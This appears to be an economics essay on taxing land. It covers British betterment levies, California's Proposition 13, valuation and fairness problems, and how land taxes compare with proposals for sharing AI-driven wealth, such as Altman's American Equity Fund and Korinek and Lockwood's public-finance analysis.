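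Britain has also tried several times to tax the gain from planning permission. An English field worth about £20,000 a hectare as farmland might sell for £2 million a hectare with permission for homes. The Labour government's Town and Country Planning Act of 1947 imposed a development charge equal to the whole gain, which would leave the field's owner with only £20,000 a hectare and no reason to sell. Many owners held out for more than the farmland value, so builders paid for the same gain twice, once to the owner and once to the government. A Conservative government abolished the charge in the early 1950s.

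Labour tried again with a 40% levy in 1967, which the Conservatives abolished soon after taking office in 1970. Labour's Development Land Tax of 1976 took up to 80% of the gain. The Conservatives cut the rate to 60% in 1979 and ended the tax in 1985.

Each repeal made the next charge harder to collect. At 80%, the owner of the hectare could sell at once and keep £416,000, or wait and hope that a repeal would let them keep the full £2 million. At 5% interest, waiting five years paid off if the chance of repeal was more than about 7%. By 1976 owners had seen two repeals in 25 years. A yearly land tax avoids much of this problem because it also charges owners who wait.

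Planning agreements, in which a developer promises affordable homes or roads in return for planning permission, have lasted much longer. A study for the government valued all developer contributions in England at £7 billion in 2018–19, about two thirds of it in affordable housing. The system may have survived because councils negotiate each agreement, so developers can usually still offer landowners enough to persuade them to sell.

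### California's Proposition 13

California did the reverse in 1978, when voters passed Proposition 13. The measure limits the basic property tax to 1% of a home's assessed value and lets the assessed value rise by no more than 2% a year until someone buys the home.

In San Francisco, the median home cost $1.72 million in June, $344,000 more than a year earlier. An owner whose home has an assessed value of $500,000 pays a basic tax of $5,000, which can rise by at most $100 a year. Someone who buys an identical house next door at the median price pays $17,200. Without the 2% limit, the long-standing owner's bill would have risen by $3,440 in a year.

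Proposition 13 gave a large gain to people who owned homes when it passed. Kenneth Rosen estimated in 1982 that each dollar cut from yearly property taxes in Northern California raised a home's price by about $7, which Nielsson and colleagues count as full capitalisation at a discount rate of about 14%. Later buyers paid for the tax cut through higher prices. The rule also discourages people from moving, because they lose their low assessment when they do. Nada Wasi and Michelle White found in 2005 that California owners' average stay in a home lengthened by about a year between 1970 and 2000, relative to owners in Texas and Florida.

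California's Proposition 13, which limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2% a year until it is sold, has lasted nearly half a century. In 2020, voters narrowly rejected a proposal to tax large commercial properties at their market value. Each year that prices rise faster than 2%, long-standing owners have more to lose from changing the rule. Denmark's 2024 deduction, which also ends when the owner sells, may create a similar group of owners.

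### Valuation, cash and recent buyers

Critics of land taxes often point out that nobody sells the land under an existing house separately. Trammell and Patel give the example of a farm, whose price includes its irrigation system. Assessors can still estimate land values by comparing sales of vacant plots, or by subtracting the cost of rebuilding the house from the price of the property. The results may be uneven, though. An economist at the lender Nykredit told Danish media that the land under apartments had long been valued far below the land under houses, The Local reports.

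The harm from a valuation error depends on the tax rate. If a tax takes a third of the rent, a 20% overvaluation raises the bill on the $10,000 plot from $3,300 to $4,000, and the owner still keeps most of the rent. If the tax is meant to take 90%, the same error raises the bill to $10,800, which is more than the land earns, and the owner would do better to abandon it. Uncertain valuations are therefore a good reason to tax well below the full rent, but a weak reason not to tax land at all. The Welsh Government is looking into a land value tax and has commissioned work on valuation methods alongside Goodwin-Hawkins (2026), *A Land Value Tax for Wales*.

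A retired couple with a valuable plot but little income may struggle to pay a land tax. Denmark offers retired homeowners a subsidised loan to cover it. Governments without such loans could let people postpone the tax until they sell or die. A couple who postponed a tax of $3,000 a year on land worth $300,000 would owe about $81,000 after 20 years at 3% interest, which the sale could easily cover. Nielsson and colleagues found that existing owners were no more likely to sell where Danish land taxes rose. But the share of homeowners over 60 fell in those areas, so older buyers seem to have chosen places with lower taxes.

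The objection about recent buyers is the hardest to answer. Suppose someone bought a plot last year for $200,000 with a $160,000 mortgage. A 5% land tax halves the plot's value and leaves the buyer owing $60,000 more than it is worth. The previous owner, who collected the gain, pays nothing. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, conclude that efficiency alone would justify taxing the full value of land, but that a fair government might tax less, depending on which households own the land.

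Phasing the tax in reduces owners' losses but doesn't eliminate them, because prices fall as soon as people expect the tax. A government could instead tax only increases in value after a certain date. Recent buyers would then lose much less, but the government would miss any gain that buyers had already paid for. In San Francisco, buyers have been paying for expected AI wealth all year, and a tax passed now would take much of its revenue from them.

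### Proposals for sharing AI's gains

The best-known AI proposal that includes land is the American Equity Fund, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described in an essay (Altman, 2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would make a yearly payment to every adult. The full rates would apply only once GDP had grown by 50%.

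Altman estimated that American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, assumed both would double in ten years, and allowed for a 15% fall in value because of the tax.

| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value after ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
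| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 |

The total of $13,600 is close to Altman's $13,500. But the 15% fall looks much too small for land. Under the price formula, a 2.5% tax lowers land prices by 15% only if the land earns about 14% of its price in rent each year. If it earns 5%, the price falls by a third and the land tax pays each adult $4,000. If it earns 3%, as land in a growing city might, the price falls by 45% and the tax pays each adult about $3,300.

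Altman suggested taxing land and buildings together at a lower rate if assessors couldn't value them separately. That would again discourage building. A theoretical study, *Optimal housing taxation with land scarcity and maintenance* (2025), finds in simulations that taxing land and structures alike is desirable only where very high taxes are politically infeasible.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes would suit an economy where machines do most of the work. They expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wage taxes raise less and less. They prove that a consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on existing wealth plus a tax on income from fixed factors such as land. For instance, a 25% consumption tax takes the same share of land rent as a 20% tax on that rent. The government can collect the consumption tax without valuing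 any land, but it has to wait until landowners spend the money.

If evasion or administrative problems limit how high consumption taxes can go, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing land and sharing the proceeds equally. In their model, the government should raise the tax until people with more land no longer tend to consume more. If it can't tell land from machines and has to tax both at one rate, that rate should be higher than it would be for machines alone, because the part that falls on land doesn't distort economic decisions.

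They apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits. They warn against heavy taxes on things whose supply only looks fixed. Rare earth deposits seem as fixed in supply as land, for example, but a high tax could stop companies from searching for new ones.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest their income, so a consumption tax would not reach that income. They suggest a yearly tax of around 4% on that capital, with much higher rates on any part of the return that is economic rent.

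The proposals that drew attention in 2026 mainly concern income and shares. The investor Vinod Khosla suggested ending federal income tax for more than 100 million Americans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). Altman proposed a four-day working week and higher taxes on the rich (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). An article in Fortune (2026) called for an American sovereign wealth fund, which would give the public a stake in growing companies.

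Khosla's tax cut would benefit landlords in the same way as a pay rise. If a supply elasticity of 0.5 applied nationwide and everyone's take-home pay rose by the same percentage, about $1,100 of a $5,000 cut would go to higher payments for existing housing. A land tax could recover part of that.

### The revenue limit

Trammell and Patel accept that land is better to tax than machines. A tax doesn't reduce the supply of land, and landlords can't move it abroad, whereas owners of robot factories can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel expect building abroad to become easier once factories no longer need skilled workers nearby. But they argue that a land tax isn't enough to limit inequality, because it can never raise more than land earns. Nobody would want to own a plot that earned $10,000 if the tax on it were $10,500.

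Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and the rough figure for the United States, with residential land included, was 8%. Korinek and Lockwood put American tax revenue at about 25% of GDP. A tax that took all land income would therefore raise roughly a fifth to a third of what American governments collect now. The $6,000 household dividend would cost about 3% of national income, or roughly 40% to 60% of all land income. Local governments already collect part of that income through property taxes.

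In the 5% model, full automation moves 62 percentage points of income from workers to the owners of machines, and a land tax reaches none of it. Altman's fund deals with this by also taxing companies, which would provide more than half of its revenue. The company tax has the weaknesses that the land tax avoids. Altman notes that companies would have reasons to move abroad, stay private, or pay out money instead of investing it.

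A land tax could raise more if land becomes scarcer. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, is 0.5, land's share eventually grows from 8% to half of all income. A tax of 80% on land rent would then raise 40% of national income, well above total US tax revenue today. If σ is 1, the same tax would never raise more than about 6%. A government doesn't have to know the value of σ before it passes the tax, because the revenue grows only if landowners' share does.
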